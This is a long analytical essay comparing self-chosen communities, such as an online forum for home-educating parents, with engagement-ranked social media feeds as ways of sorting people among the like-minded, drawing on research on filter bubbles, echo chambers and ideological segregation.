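# Chosen communities and algorithmic feeds: two ways people are sorted among the like-minded

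## Joining a group and being sorted by a feed

People tend to hear more from those who agree with them than from those who do not. They arrange much of this themselves by joining clubs, choosing a newspaper, and following some accounts online while ignoring others. Since the 2010s, social media companies have added ranked feeds, which order posts by predicting what each user will respond to. These feeds can surround a person with similar voices without that person joining anything. Scholars disagree about whether this is new or an extension of an old habit. The answer matters for policy because if feeds sort people as clubs do, only faster, then a society long used to clubs has less reason to worry about feeds.

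Marta and Owen are two invented parents, each with a child who is unhappy at school. Marta hears from a friend about an online forum for families who teach their children at home. She looks it up, reads the rules, creates an account and posts a question about maths, which four members answer. She comes back the next evening and starts to recognise usernames. Within a few months, most of what she reads about education comes from parents who have already taken their children out of school. She could name the week she joined, and the other members know she is there because she argues with them about phonics.

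Owen never looks for anything. One lunchtime TikTok shows him a clip of a mother teaching fractions at a kitchen table, and he watches it to the end. He does not like it, comment on it or follow the account. The next clip is about football, and he swipes it away after two seconds. TikTok lists both finishing and skipping a video among the signals behind its main feed, called For You. The system also compares him with other users. If a stranger has engaged with two of the same videos as Owen, it may predict that he will respond to a third video the stranger engaged with. So the next day TikTok shows him a clip about a child who dreads Monday mornings, and later one by a former teacher who has lost faith in classrooms. Owen lingers on those too. After a few months the parents in his feed hold much the same views as the members of Marta's forum. He could not say when this started, and the people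 whose viewing shaped his feed have never heard of him.

Real feeds are more varied than this. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to each other and promotes a variety of topics, so Owen would still see some football.

### Who filters, and who chose the filter

Marta chose to join a group of like-minded people, which is active sorting. Owen's case is passive sorting, because a system inferred his tastes from his behaviour and placed him among similar content. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between two kinds of filter. In self-selected personalisation, a person deliberately chooses which sources, people or groups to hear from. In pre-selected personalisation, a website, advertiser or other actor chooses for the person, often without any deliberate choice by that person. Other writers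 call these explicit and implicit personalisation.

In one passage, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues define self-selection more narrowly, as choosing to encounter only like-minded opinions. The looser definition is more useful, because hardly anyone would meet the narrower one. Marta still watches the evening news, and the research they review suggests she is typical, since people who use a lot of partisan media also use more mainstream news than average.

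Self-selection is much older than the internet. Communication researchers use the term selective exposure for people's tendency to choose information that fits what they already believe. They recorded it in the American election campaign of 1940, when Democrats and Republicans each saw more of their own party's campaign. Dutch society was once organised along similar lines, under a system known as pillarisation. A Catholic was likely to read a Catholic newspaper, play in a Catholic sports club and listen to Catholic radio, though historians have since questioned how rigid the pillars were. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found much weaker evidence that people avoid news they disagree with than that they choose news they agree with. In *The truth behind filter bubbles*, Fletcher argues that the fair comparison for feeds is with people's real offline habits, which often means a couple of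 favourite outlets, rather than with an imaginary reader who samples everything.

People sometimes choose pre-selected personalisation, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues show with the example of Facebook. Some people know that Facebook personalises its feed and use it for that reason, to get a curated selection of news about their friends. Others use the same feed without realising that it is personalised. Whether personalisation is self-selected or pre-selected depends on who does the filtering, which is a separate question from whether the person chose to be sorted that way, and every combination occurs.

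| | The person chose to be sorted this way | The person did not choose it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person's own selections do the filtering** | Marta joins a forum for home-educating parents | Someone follows old classmates and colleagues to keep in touch, and most of them happen to vote the same way |
| **A system does the filtering** | Someone opens Facebook because it picks out the posts worth seeing | Someone takes the Facebook feed for a complete list of friends' posts |

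The classmates don't fit the 2016 definitions well, because those count only deliberate choice as self-selection. They belong in the table because of homophily, the tendency of people's contacts to resemble them. Homophily can come from preference or just from who is available to meet. Even without an algorithm, a person can choose every contact and still not have chosen the slant that results.

Many people use a ranked feed knowingly. In a poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds (which show only posts from followed accounts, newest first) to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. But the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

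A person can want a filter without choosing what it lets through. Owen probably knows that TikTok personalises his feed, and may like the app for it. In that sense he chose the filtering, as the contented Facebook user did. But he never asked for content about home education, so on that subject he belongs with the people who did not choose. A person's place in the table can therefore depend on whether one asks about the app or about the views it shows.

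Two better-known terms, echo chamber and filter bubble, do not correspond to the divisions in this table, and writers often use them interchangeably. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated; on some definitions they also learn to distrust outsiders. A filter bubble is a narrowed view produced by a system's personalisation. According to the literature review in the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, "echo chamber" describes where people have ended up, however they got there, while "filter bubble" means that ranking algorithms put them there. The review adds that data from a single platform cannot reveal an echo chamber, because someone with a very partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. The same applies to Marta and Owen, whose forum and feed are each only part of what they see. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber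 Research* (Hartmann, 2024) links much of the dispute over whether echo chambers exist to differences in how researchers define and measure them.

The isolation index measures segregation as conservatives' average exposure to conservatives minus liberals' average exposure to conservatives, in percentage points. If the typical conservative uses outlets whose audience is 60% conservative, and the typical liberal uses outlets whose audience is 50% conservative, the index is 10. An index of zero means no segregation. People who worry about segregation usually fear that it leads to polarisation, which can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarisation is disagreement over policy. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, and it can grow even when policy views don't change.

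### How a ranked feed works

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the feeds of Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit and found the same basic pipeline in all five. The system gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each, sorts them, and then learns from what the user does.

A feed gathers a limited set of posts before ranking them because no system can score everything. Facebook's software collects posts from the user's friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts them to roughly 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. A companion system adds posts from Pages and groups that the user may never have followed. X also combines posts from followed accounts with posts from the whole platform. To find posts from the whole platform, its software turns the user's history into one list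 of numbers and each post into another, multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

The algorithm then predicts engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, replies, likes and watching time. Companies care about larger goals, such as revenue and whether users will still be around next year, but nobody can trace those back to a single post, whereas a click can be counted within a second. Engagement therefore serves as a stand-in, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The prediction is based mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity is itself judged largely by past behaviour, so two users are alike if they engaged with the same things. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second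 videos and skipping half of them, leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos.

To sort the posts, the system boils its predictions down to one number for each. X published the code for its For You feed in January 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the version from May of that year estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, pausing on a post, and blocking its author. It then computes:

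score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as blocking carry negative weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. Another post with a 20% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and the same chance of a block scores 0.20. The first post ranks higher, though the user is half as likely to like it. The weights determine which reactions the feed rewards. People set them by hand in the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018. Other rules also affect the order. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author before it sorts, Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row, and both companies insert advertisements.

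Finally, the system records the user's response and uses it in the next round of recommendations, so the feed and the user's habits can keep shaping each other. This step is unusually informative on TikTok because the app shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so every video yields a measurement of how long the user was willing to watch. Even so, the predictions are poor in any single case. Narayanan reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. But sorting people requires matching niche material to the kinds of people who may be receptive to it, and the systems do better at this in the aggregate.

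Feeds can also turn passive sorting into active sorting. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists, among the system's predictions, how likely a user is to join a group. After a few more months of lingering on posts, Owen might see a suggestion for a home-education group, click on it, and become a member much as Marta did. He would have decided to join, but from options that a system selected based on what he watched.

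### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The argument about such filters began before the technology existed. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newswire and compose a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", which he called The Daily Me. Elon University's database of predictions, which includes this passage, also shows that he expected readers to want a more serendipitous paper, The Daily Us, on Sunday afternoons, and that he pictured a knob for turning personalisation up or down. In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2001) warned that citizens with a perfect Daily Me would lose the chance encounters and common experiences that a democracy needs. The filter that worried him was mostly self-selected, with components "fully chosen in advance", and he called it "a difference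 of degree if not of kind" from the old choice among newspapers and magazines. Yet one of his examples, the TiVo television recorder, was already learning its owners' tastes and suggesting programmes. A decade later the activist Eli Pariser focused on that kind of inference. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes "prediction engines" that build a separate universe of information for each user, and argues that this is new because people are alone in it, cannot see it and did not choose it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2016, the year ByteDance launched TikTok, and found little to justify the alarm, but partly because personalisation on news sites was still at an early stage.

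### Six questions to ask of any case

Marta and Owen ended up surrounded by the same opinions, so counting those opinions wouldn't show how their situations differ. The differences appear in the answers to six questions.

1. Who starts the sorting? Marta went looking for the forum. TikTok put the first clip in front of Owen.
2. From what signal? Marta signed up and wrote a post, and meant both as expressions of interest. Owen's signal was a minute of attention, which could as easily have come from disapproval or from boredom.
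3. Does the person know? Nobody joins a forum for home-educating parents by accident. Owen may know in general that the app personalises and still take the run of clips as evidence that everyone is giving up on schools.
4. Do the people sorted together know and talk to one another? Marta's fellow members can answer her, correct her and notice if she disappears. The viewers whose histories overlap with Owen's are strangers to him and to each other.
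5. How does one leave? Marta can stop logging in, at the price of some acquaintances. Owen can press "Not interested", filter out keywords or refresh the whole feed, provided he has noticed that there is something to leave.
6. What is the sorting for? Parents use the forum to trade advice. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describe companies that tune their feeds for long sessions and frequent return visits, because those are the attention they sell to advertisers.

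## Reasons to think unchosen sorting is different in kind, and the replies

Pariser grants that people have always consumed media that suited their interests and ignored much of the rest. He argues that feeds are new because of differences in consent, awareness and solitude. Other writers have since added that feeds adjust constantly, learn from impulses, and apply a single company's rule to what millions of people see. Each of these six reasons shows a difference in kind only if it would still separate a feed from a very large or fast-changing club. Consent and awareness, the most intuitive of the six, are weak by this test. Impulse and scale are stronger, though much of the support for them is still theoretical.

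### Consent

Pariser contrasts personalised filters with Fox News, a conservative television channel, and *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. Someone who turns to either has chosen a kind of filter and, like someone putting on tinted glasses, can guess how it will change what they see. People don't choose personalised filters in this way, and he expected these filters to become harder to avoid because they raise profits. The argument assumes that people choose their clubs and outlets, and that this choice makes the resulting slant more acceptable.

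The political philosopher Michael Walzer disputes the first assumption. In *The Communitarian Critique of Liberalism* (1990), he calls it a mistake to think that existing associations are entirely or even largely voluntary. People inherit a class, a religion and often a party, and many of the groups they join later merely express those identities. He points out that the best predictor of how Americans voted was how their parents had voted, and that even independents had inherited their independence. Walzer also discusses the subject in *On Involuntary Association* (1998) and his book *Politics and Passion* (2004). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* likewise counts childhood families and states as non-voluntary, and notes that nobody could have consented to many of their core associations. A Dutch child born into the Catholic pillar did not choose it, just as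 Owen did not choose his feed.

Some inherited ties are easy to leave, as a reviewer of Walzer's book objected in the Claremont Review of Books. People stop going to church, move to another town, or vote for the party their parents disliked. Walzer's earlier essay can accommodate this, because it treats ties as voluntary when people can leave them. He writes that "the permanent possibility of divorce" makes a marriage voluntary, and that any affiliation is voluntary when alternatives are easily available. Owen's feed is fairly voluntary by that standard, since he can reset it in seconds without losing friends. But his alternatives are more limited, because the other large platforms rank posts in much the same way, and a person who switches platforms may soon be back among the same opinions.

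A feed also differs from an inherited group in that its users owe it nothing. Mises Review's *Liberty But Not Yet* (2005) quotes a passage in which Walzer considers testing the groups people grow up in by asking whether they would have chosen them if free to do so. He rejects the test because people may reasonably carry on with a way of life they never chose. That defence suits a family or a church, which helped to make its members who they are and can claim some loyalty in return. Since a feed has no such claim, it seems fair to ask what its users would have chosen.

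Researchers could put that question to users by showing them an accurate description of what their feed has become and offering to keep it or clear it. If most people kept it, it would matter little that they hadn't chosen it at the start. If many cleared it and didn't drift back, the feed had been sorting them in a way they rejected once they saw it. Researchers could make forum members the same offer, with an equally easy way out, for comparison.

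### Awareness

Viewers of a partisan channel mostly know what they are watching, but Pariser complains that Google doesn't tell its users what it has inferred about them or why it is showing them particular results. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got news of the spill, while the other got investment information and never learned why. He argues that because users did not pick the criteria, they can easily take the results for an unbiased picture.

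Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, explains why this might do harm. He imagines someone who believes that the Paleo diet is best and gathers a circle of trusted peers because they believe it too. Their agreement is almost no evidence that he is right, since he picked them for it. To avoid overconfidence, he must remember how he picked them and discount their agreement accordingly. Marta knows that everyone on her forum either home-educates or is thinking about it, so she can avoid taking their enthusiasm as typical of parents. Owen might suspect that his clips are unrepresentative, but he can't tell by how much. Nguyen adds that even people who know that filters exist usually can't get the details they would need to correct for them.

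But the Paleo enthusiast chose his own circle, and he is still likely to forget to discount its agreement. The same is true of people in another of Nguyen's examples, who pick Facebook friends for their company and then rely on them for news. Knowing how a group formed protects people only if they keep it in mind.

Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, reports that younger people rate their understanding of algorithms more highly because they are more confident, not because they know more. This is a reason to doubt that the awareness problem will fade as a generation raised on feeds grows up.

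The BP story has not held up well as a guide to search engines. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) cites three 2018 studies of Google searches in the United States and Germany, which found that people with different interests got largely overlapping results. *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (Dahlgren, 2021) describes a German study of 4,000 volunteers in which only 1% to 3% of identical political searches returned very different results. If search engines personalize results this little, their hidden filtering can't do much damage. These findings don't transfer easily to TikTok, though, because people open a For You feed without typing a query, so they lack the shared starting point of an identical search.

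A company could remove much of the difference in awareness by explaining its selections, which suggests that ranked feeds need not hide them. The explanation would have to be specific, since "We personalise your feed" would not help Owen judge how many parents are giving up on schools. An experiment could ask feed users and forum members to estimate how widely the public shares their views, then tell half of each group how their sources were selected. If the explanation corrected the feed users' estimates, and the forum members had been more accurate from the start, Pariser would have a good case. If forum members overestimated public agreement just as much despite knowing they were among like-minded people, awareness would matter less than he thought.

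### Solitude

Someone who watches a cable channel devoted to golf shares a frame of reference with its other viewers. Pariser says that in a filter bubble, by contrast, "you're the only person", and he describes the bubble as a centrifugal force that pulls people apart.

Taken literally, this is an exaggeration. A ranked feed works by comparing users, so people with histories like Owen's will see many of the same clips. Most golf viewers never meet each other either. Bruns goes further, arguing that social media tend to mix people. Relatives, colleagues and friends from various hobbies all end up in one person's network, which researchers call context collapse. In a Pew survey that he cites, taken before the 2016 American election, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter of social media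 users had blocked or unfriended someone over political posts, which would have been largely unnecessary if they saw only views they shared. But those figures describe networks of contacts, so they are less informative about a feed like Owen's, which can fill with strangers' videos whether he follows anyone or not.

Pariser's argument is stronger if it concerns whether people recognize that they belong to a group, rather than what content they share. Members of a club know that they are members, so they can argue with each other, elect officers, or split into two clubs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that associations formed to express a view give members a louder voice than they would have alone, and can act as a check on governments and other interest groups. Bruns points to similar benefits online, where members of vulnerable minorities find and support each other. Marta's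 forum, for example, could petition the education ministry. The parents whose viewing overlaps with Owen's also share an outlook, but they can't act together in these ways because they don't know that they are a group. Making the audience larger wouldn't change that, so this comes closer to a difference in kind than Pariser's other two points.

Comment sections and recommended groups weaken the contrast, since they let viewers discover each other. This can be tested when a platform changes its rules and like-minded viewers lose something they valued. Pariser was right that they were alone if each person just notices that the app has become duller, but they were less alone than he believed if they can organise a protest, as forum members would.

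### Whether a chosen group is harder to leave

Keeping company with like-minded people has its own dangers. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where some relevant voices are missing, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outside voices. A bubble can form by accident, through friendship or an algorithm, and information can burst it because the person inside has no particular reason to reject what was missing. An echo chamber is harder to break up because membership requires agreement with certain core beliefs, which include reasons to trust insiders and discredit everyone else.

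Nguyen's main example comes from Jamieson and Cappella's research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media so persistently that his listeners had a reason to dismiss a contrary report before they heard it. Some groups even treat disagreement as confirmation. Members of one Reddit forum believed that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child-trafficking ring. When one of them went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police, the forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

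If Nguyen is right, a group that someone chose to join can be much harder to leave than a feed that sorted them without their choosing it. Suppose the regulars on Marta's forum begin to say that teachers lie to protect their jobs, and that any study favouring schools was paid for by the teachers' union. A good study will no longer change her mind, and if she says she believes it, she may lose the people she talks to every evening. If Owen's feed has only left out happy schoolchildren, meeting a few might be enough to change his mind.

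The implication holds for that pair of cases, but choice doesn't explain the difference. Nguyen describes the escape of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised his child to lead the movement. Black did not choose that world, and got out only after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, repeatedly invited Black to Shabbat dinner and slowly earned Black's trust. Black then took years to rebuild a view of the world. The members of an echo chamber also don't need to know each other. Limbaugh's listeners were mostly strangers, as Owen's fellow viewers are. If the former teacher in Owen's feed tells him that schools systematically deceive parents, and he comes to trust her, he could delete the app that evening and still distrust schools.

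So the difficulty of leaving seems to depend on whether people have learned to discredit outsiders, which can happen in a club, in a family or through a feed. This makes some familiar evidence harder to interpret. Dahlgren cites a finding that visitors to white supremacist websites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. He takes this as a sign that even extremists don't avoid opposing information. The finding is good evidence against a bubble but no evidence against an echo chamber, because members of an echo chamber can read the newspaper every day without believing it.

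Nguyen's theory can explain almost any result. If exposure to the other side changes someone's mind, we can conclude that the person was in a bubble, and if it fails, that the person was in an echo chamber. Fletcher describes an American experiment in which Republicans received messages from Democrats on Twitter, and Democrats from Republicans, and both groups became more entrenched. Perhaps they had already learned to distrust the other side, or perhaps exposure is less effective than Nguyen supposes. To find out, researchers would have to measure trust in outside sources before the exposure, among both forum members and heavy feed users. If low trust predicted resistance equally well in both groups, it would matter little whether people had chosen their community or been sorted by an algorithm.

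### Constant adjustment

In what Pariser called a "you loop", a click brings more of the same material, which brings more clicks. Dahlgren compares this to the feedback from a live microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker, which builds until it howls. Owen's feed can change by tomorrow because he watched one clip to the end. Clubs don't behave like this. Marta's forum has rules, regulars and a subject, and it will be much the same next month whatever her mood tonight.

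Speed alone proves little, because a feed that responds to every click can lead someone out of a narrow range of material as quickly as it led them in. The argument also requires that the small adjustments add up in one direction and take the person further than they would have gone alone.

Dahlgren accepts the modest claim that what a person watches affects what the system recommends next, and calls it strong but trivial. He rejects the further claim that this leads to a society in which people see no opposing information and grow more polarised. Some mathematical models and simulations produce extremely large bubbles, but studies of actual people find virtually none. One likely reason is that people don't give the system a consistent enough signal. They prefer information that supports their views, but only moderately. A meta-analysis that Dahlgren cites put this preference at 0.36 standard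 deviations in general and 0.46 for politics. People also sometimes seek out information that challenges their views, because it is useful or they are curious.

Fletcher, who compares feeds with people's own habits, found that online news readers in the UK spread their attention over more outlets than offline readers did. In the UK, the US, Italy and Australia, his team found that people who came across news while using social media for something else got news from more sources than people who didn't use social media. The effect was strongest among the young and those with little interest in news. People who used search engines for news also had a more even mix of left-leaning and right-leaning sources than people who relied on their own selections. An algorithm can therefore skew someone's news and still leave it more balanced than the person's own choices would.

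This is the best reply to the fear of runaway narrowing, at least for news, but it has limits that Fletcher partly acknowledges. In eight of the twelve countries where his team compared online and offline news audiences, the online audiences were slightly more polarised. Counting news outlets would also miss a change in what Owen hears about schools, since hardly any of it comes from news outlets. And after years of scrolling, people's own selections are no longer an independent baseline, because the feed has helped to shape them.

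Bruns also finds little evidence for filter bubbles, and the network maps he cites are reassuring. Before the 2017 German election, for instance, followers of most parties' Facebook pages still met on pages about entertainment and sport, and only followers of the far-right AfD diverged much. But the finding is hard to apply to Owen because of how Bruns defines the term. He proposes that a filter bubble emerges when a group of participants *choose* to communicate preferentially with each other. This definition is useful for mapping networks, but it excludes a person who silently watches what a system selects, however narrow the selection becomes.

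A better test would follow individual users for months and record both the slant of what the feed offers them and the slant of what they pick from a balanced menu. If the offers shift for a few weeks and then settle close to the picks, the feed has only reached people's existing tastes faster than a club would have. If the offers keep moving beyond the picks and the picks follow, the feed, which was built to predict people's tastes, is changing them.

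### Impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues against the assumption, which economists call revealed preference, that what people do shows what they want. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without quite meaning to. The guest may be hoping that the host will put the bowl out of reach. A considerate host who refills it because the guest ate so much will make matters worse. A platform is like a host who can also engineer each crisp with great precision.

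Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't appeal can the deliberate self decide whether to stop. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows roughly what will happen if it does. Let *q* be the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants another, and *p* the probability that an item grips the impulsive self. The average session, for anyone who opens the app, then lasts

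1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items.

The first term is the number of items the user wanted, and the second is the number watched after the user had had enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the time spent on each item would have been worth 1 to the user elsewhere, and that a wanted item has a benefit of 1.5 and an unwanted one has none. Each wanted item then has a net value of 0.5, and each unwanted one has a net value of −1.

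| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More worthwhile videos | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More gripping videos | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more gripping videos | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds look identical to a company that measures session length, yet one has made the user happier and the other has removed most of the benefit. With the fourth feed, the user's deliberate self foresees a loss and stays away. Usage would climb as the videos became more gripping, then drop abruptly to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. The model assumes that the company wants only to make users happy, so the problem comes from learning about people by watching what they do.

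The argument implies that joining a community gives the deliberate self more chances to intervene than a feed does. Marta had to take several steps to join the forum, and she could have given up at any of them. For Owen, not swiping was enough, so his feed may collect the views that hold his attention rather than the ones he would endorse.

Those needn't be views he agrees with. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on research into posts that attract attention by making people angry. A person can be furious at an opponent's post and still give it a lot of attention. If anger drives the ranking, a feed could end up showing more posts from the other side, especially the most irritating ones, and fewer from friends. Impulse is therefore a reason to think that feeds sort people differently from clubs, but it gives little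 reason to expect feeds to sort them among the like-minded.

Dahlgren agrees that a click doesn't reveal a preference, and uses the point against Pariser. An atheist may visit a religious website to find arguments for a debate, and someone may "like" a post for the benefit of those who will see the like. If clicks mislead this often, no system can make the media the perfect reflection of a person's desires that Pariser feared. Both arguments can be right, because a feed that gets people's preferences wrong will not enclose them neatly in their own opinions but can still show them a great deal that they don't want.

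The more damaging reply is that people don't always think carefully before joining a group, and when they do, they may not consider whether what they will hear there is true. According to Nguyen, Jamieson and Cappella suggest that people enter echo chambers for the sense of belonging. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that some of what a feed offers is less like crisps than like salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and that appealing to impulse doesn't always leave people worse off. They choose to treat what a person wants on reflection as what that person really wants, which someone who enjoys an idle hour of football clips might dispute.

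A platform could settle part of this by ranking one feed by engagement and another by what the same users said, a day later, they were glad to have seen. If the two feeds had the same slant, acting on impulse would waste people's time without changing whom they heard from. If their slants differed greatly, the engagement feed would be sorting people in a way they would not have chosen.

### Scale and purpose

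A platform has one ranking formula, tuned largely for engagement, and changing a single weight can alter what millions of people see on the same day. Clubs' rules are written by thousands of separate committees for all sorts of reasons, and no one club's rules have consequences on that scale. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model the loop between users' behaviour and the visibility a ranking algorithm gives to posts, and find that rewarding likes or reshares more heavily amplifies misinformation.

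Television networks also reached millions, with a few editors choosing the programmes and advertisers paying for them, so neither size nor a commercial motive is new. The motive may not be the underlying cause of the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues derive their results for a company with no interest in profit. Groups can also have worse purposes than engagement. Nguyen thinks people probably set up or maintain echo chambers on purpose, to gain power over what others believe. A company selling advertisements, by contrast, usually doesn't mind which opinions keep its users watching.

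The effects on individual users also look small in much of the research. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large panel surveys, one on the 2020 American election and one on the Covid-19 pandemic, with records of what participants did online. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Experiments that altered people's feeds have had mixed results. Political attitudes changed little in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but changed somewhat in a later study of X.

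Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such studies overlook a second effect. Ranking gives some messages more attention than others. The politicians, journalists and hobbyists who post learn which kinds of messages spread and write more of them. Over time this changes what is available to everyone, including people who never use a ranked feed.

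An experiment on individual users can't detect this, because everyone in it draws on the same supply of posts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of a platform's political posts would be hostile if nobody ranked them. After years of ranking, posters have learned that hostile posts do better, and the share has risen to 15%. Researchers now give half their volunteers a chronological feed, in which 15% of the political posts are hostile, and leave the rest with a ranked feed, in which 18% are. They report a difference of three percentage points. But the ranked group's figure is eight points higher than it would be without any ranking on the platform, and even the chronological group's is five points higher. Garrett's design can't detect the change in supply either, because it compares heavier and lighter users of platforms whose content had already changed for both.

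The supply effect strengthens the argument from scale because clubs have no equivalent. A club that rewards hostility mostly gets hostile members. The effect also complicates the comparison between Marta and Owen. If people on Marta's forum share clips and articles designed to do well in ranked feeds, her chosen group passes on material that the ranking helped to create. But the supply effect isn't strictly sorting, since ranking could make posts angrier for everybody without placing anyone among the like-minded.

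Clementson's article is a commentary that proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure its size. Newspaper editors were also writing headlines to suit their readers long before anyone ranked a feed. Producers' tactics also make readers' preferences harder to infer. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to show that patterns of engagement with misinformation need not reflect what readers prefer, because those who want to spread it can exploit moderately inattentive readers. So when hostile posts multiply, researchers can't tell from click counts whether readers wanted them.

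A sudden change in a platform's ranking formula would give them a better chance. If publishers who depended on the platform soon changed what they wrote, while similar publishers who didn't depend on it carried on as before, the ranking had been shaping the supply. The company would have to have made the change for its own reasons, because if it was responding to a shift in readers' tastes, the publishers might have been too.

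## Clubs, workplaces and neighbourhoods

People who complain about feeds often assume that users would otherwise mix with people who disagree with them. When Sunstein worried about the Daily Me in 2001, he contrasted it with streets, parks and offices, where people come across opinions they didn't seek out. If he was right about those places, a feed that surrounds Owen with one view of schooling may keep him from views he would otherwise have heard. He has less to lose if his friends, colleagues and neighbours already agree with him on most things.

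### How like-minded ordinary company is

In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, a working paper that preceded their 2011 journal article, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) checked Sunstein's assumption by measuring American news websites, older media and face-to-face company on the same scale. They scored each outlet by the conservative share of its audience, counting only people who call themselves conservative or liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average score of the outlets they use. Online, in 2009, the average conservative's exposure was 60.6%, about what someone would get from reading only usatoday.com. The average liberal's was 53.1%, close to that of someone reading only cnn.com. The isolation index is the difference between the two, 7.5 percentage points.

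The index also measures how much sorting reduces chance meetings between conservatives and liberals. Suppose each visitor to a news site meets another of its visitors at random. If everybody used the same site, 49% of these meetings would pair a conservative with a liberal. On the sites people actually used, 45% would. That is about 8% fewer, which equals the index apart from rounding.

The economists measured offline company with the 2006 General Social Survey. It asked people how many of their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and so on they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal, and how many strongly conservative. The answers were given in ranges, so the economists used midpoints. If someone reported two to five strong liberals at work and one strong conservative, the economists counted 3.5 liberals and 1 conservative, which made that person's workplace 22% conservative.

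| Setting | Conservatives' exposure to conservatives (%) | Liberals' exposure to conservatives (%) | Isolation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 67.7 | 66.0 | 1.8 |
| Online news | 60.6 | 53.1 | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 61.2 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 62.5 | 48.0 | 14.5 |
| Work | 59.6 | 42.8 | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 62.7 | 43.9 | 18.7 |
| Family | 69.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 |
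| People they trust | 67.5 | 37.2 | 30.3 |

Every kind of personal contact in the table is more segregated than any of the news media, so Sunstein was too hopeful about the workplace. But the middle columns show that these groups still mixed liberals and conservatives. Nearly half of the strong partisans whom the average liberal knew through clubs, schools, associations and places of worship were conservatives, as were more than a third of those the average liberal trusted.

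The order of the settings also counts against the idea that choice produces like-mindedness. Voluntary associations, which people choose, are the least segregated of the five. Families, which people don't choose apart from their spouses, are more segregated than workplaces or neighbourhoods. Trusted friends, whom people choose most carefully, are the most segregated. A likely explanation is that people choose for different reasons. Someone who joins a choir wants to sing, and accepts the other members whatever their politics. Someone deciding whom to confide in is more likely to care about the other person's opinions, or at least to know them.

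That last possibility is a problem for the data. People may learn the politics of like-minded acquaintances sooner, or assume agreement where there is none. The survey also counted only acquaintances with strong views. The index would be 9.4 if Americans met random residents of their own postal area, but it is 18.7 for the neighbours they actually know. Part of the difference may come from people befriending the neighbours most like themselves. Nobody can tell how large that part is, because the lower figure is based on people's descriptions of their own politics and the higher one on their descriptions of other people's.

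The online figure is a more robust measurement. It depends on how visits are counted, but even a minute-by-minute count raises it to only 10.8. Gentzkow and Shapiro also calculated that it would be at most 10.2 if every site too small for them to measure had an entirely conservative or entirely liberal readership. Sites ranked below fiftieth in size were more segregated, with an index of 21.3, higher than that of neighbourhoods, but they received under 7% of visits.

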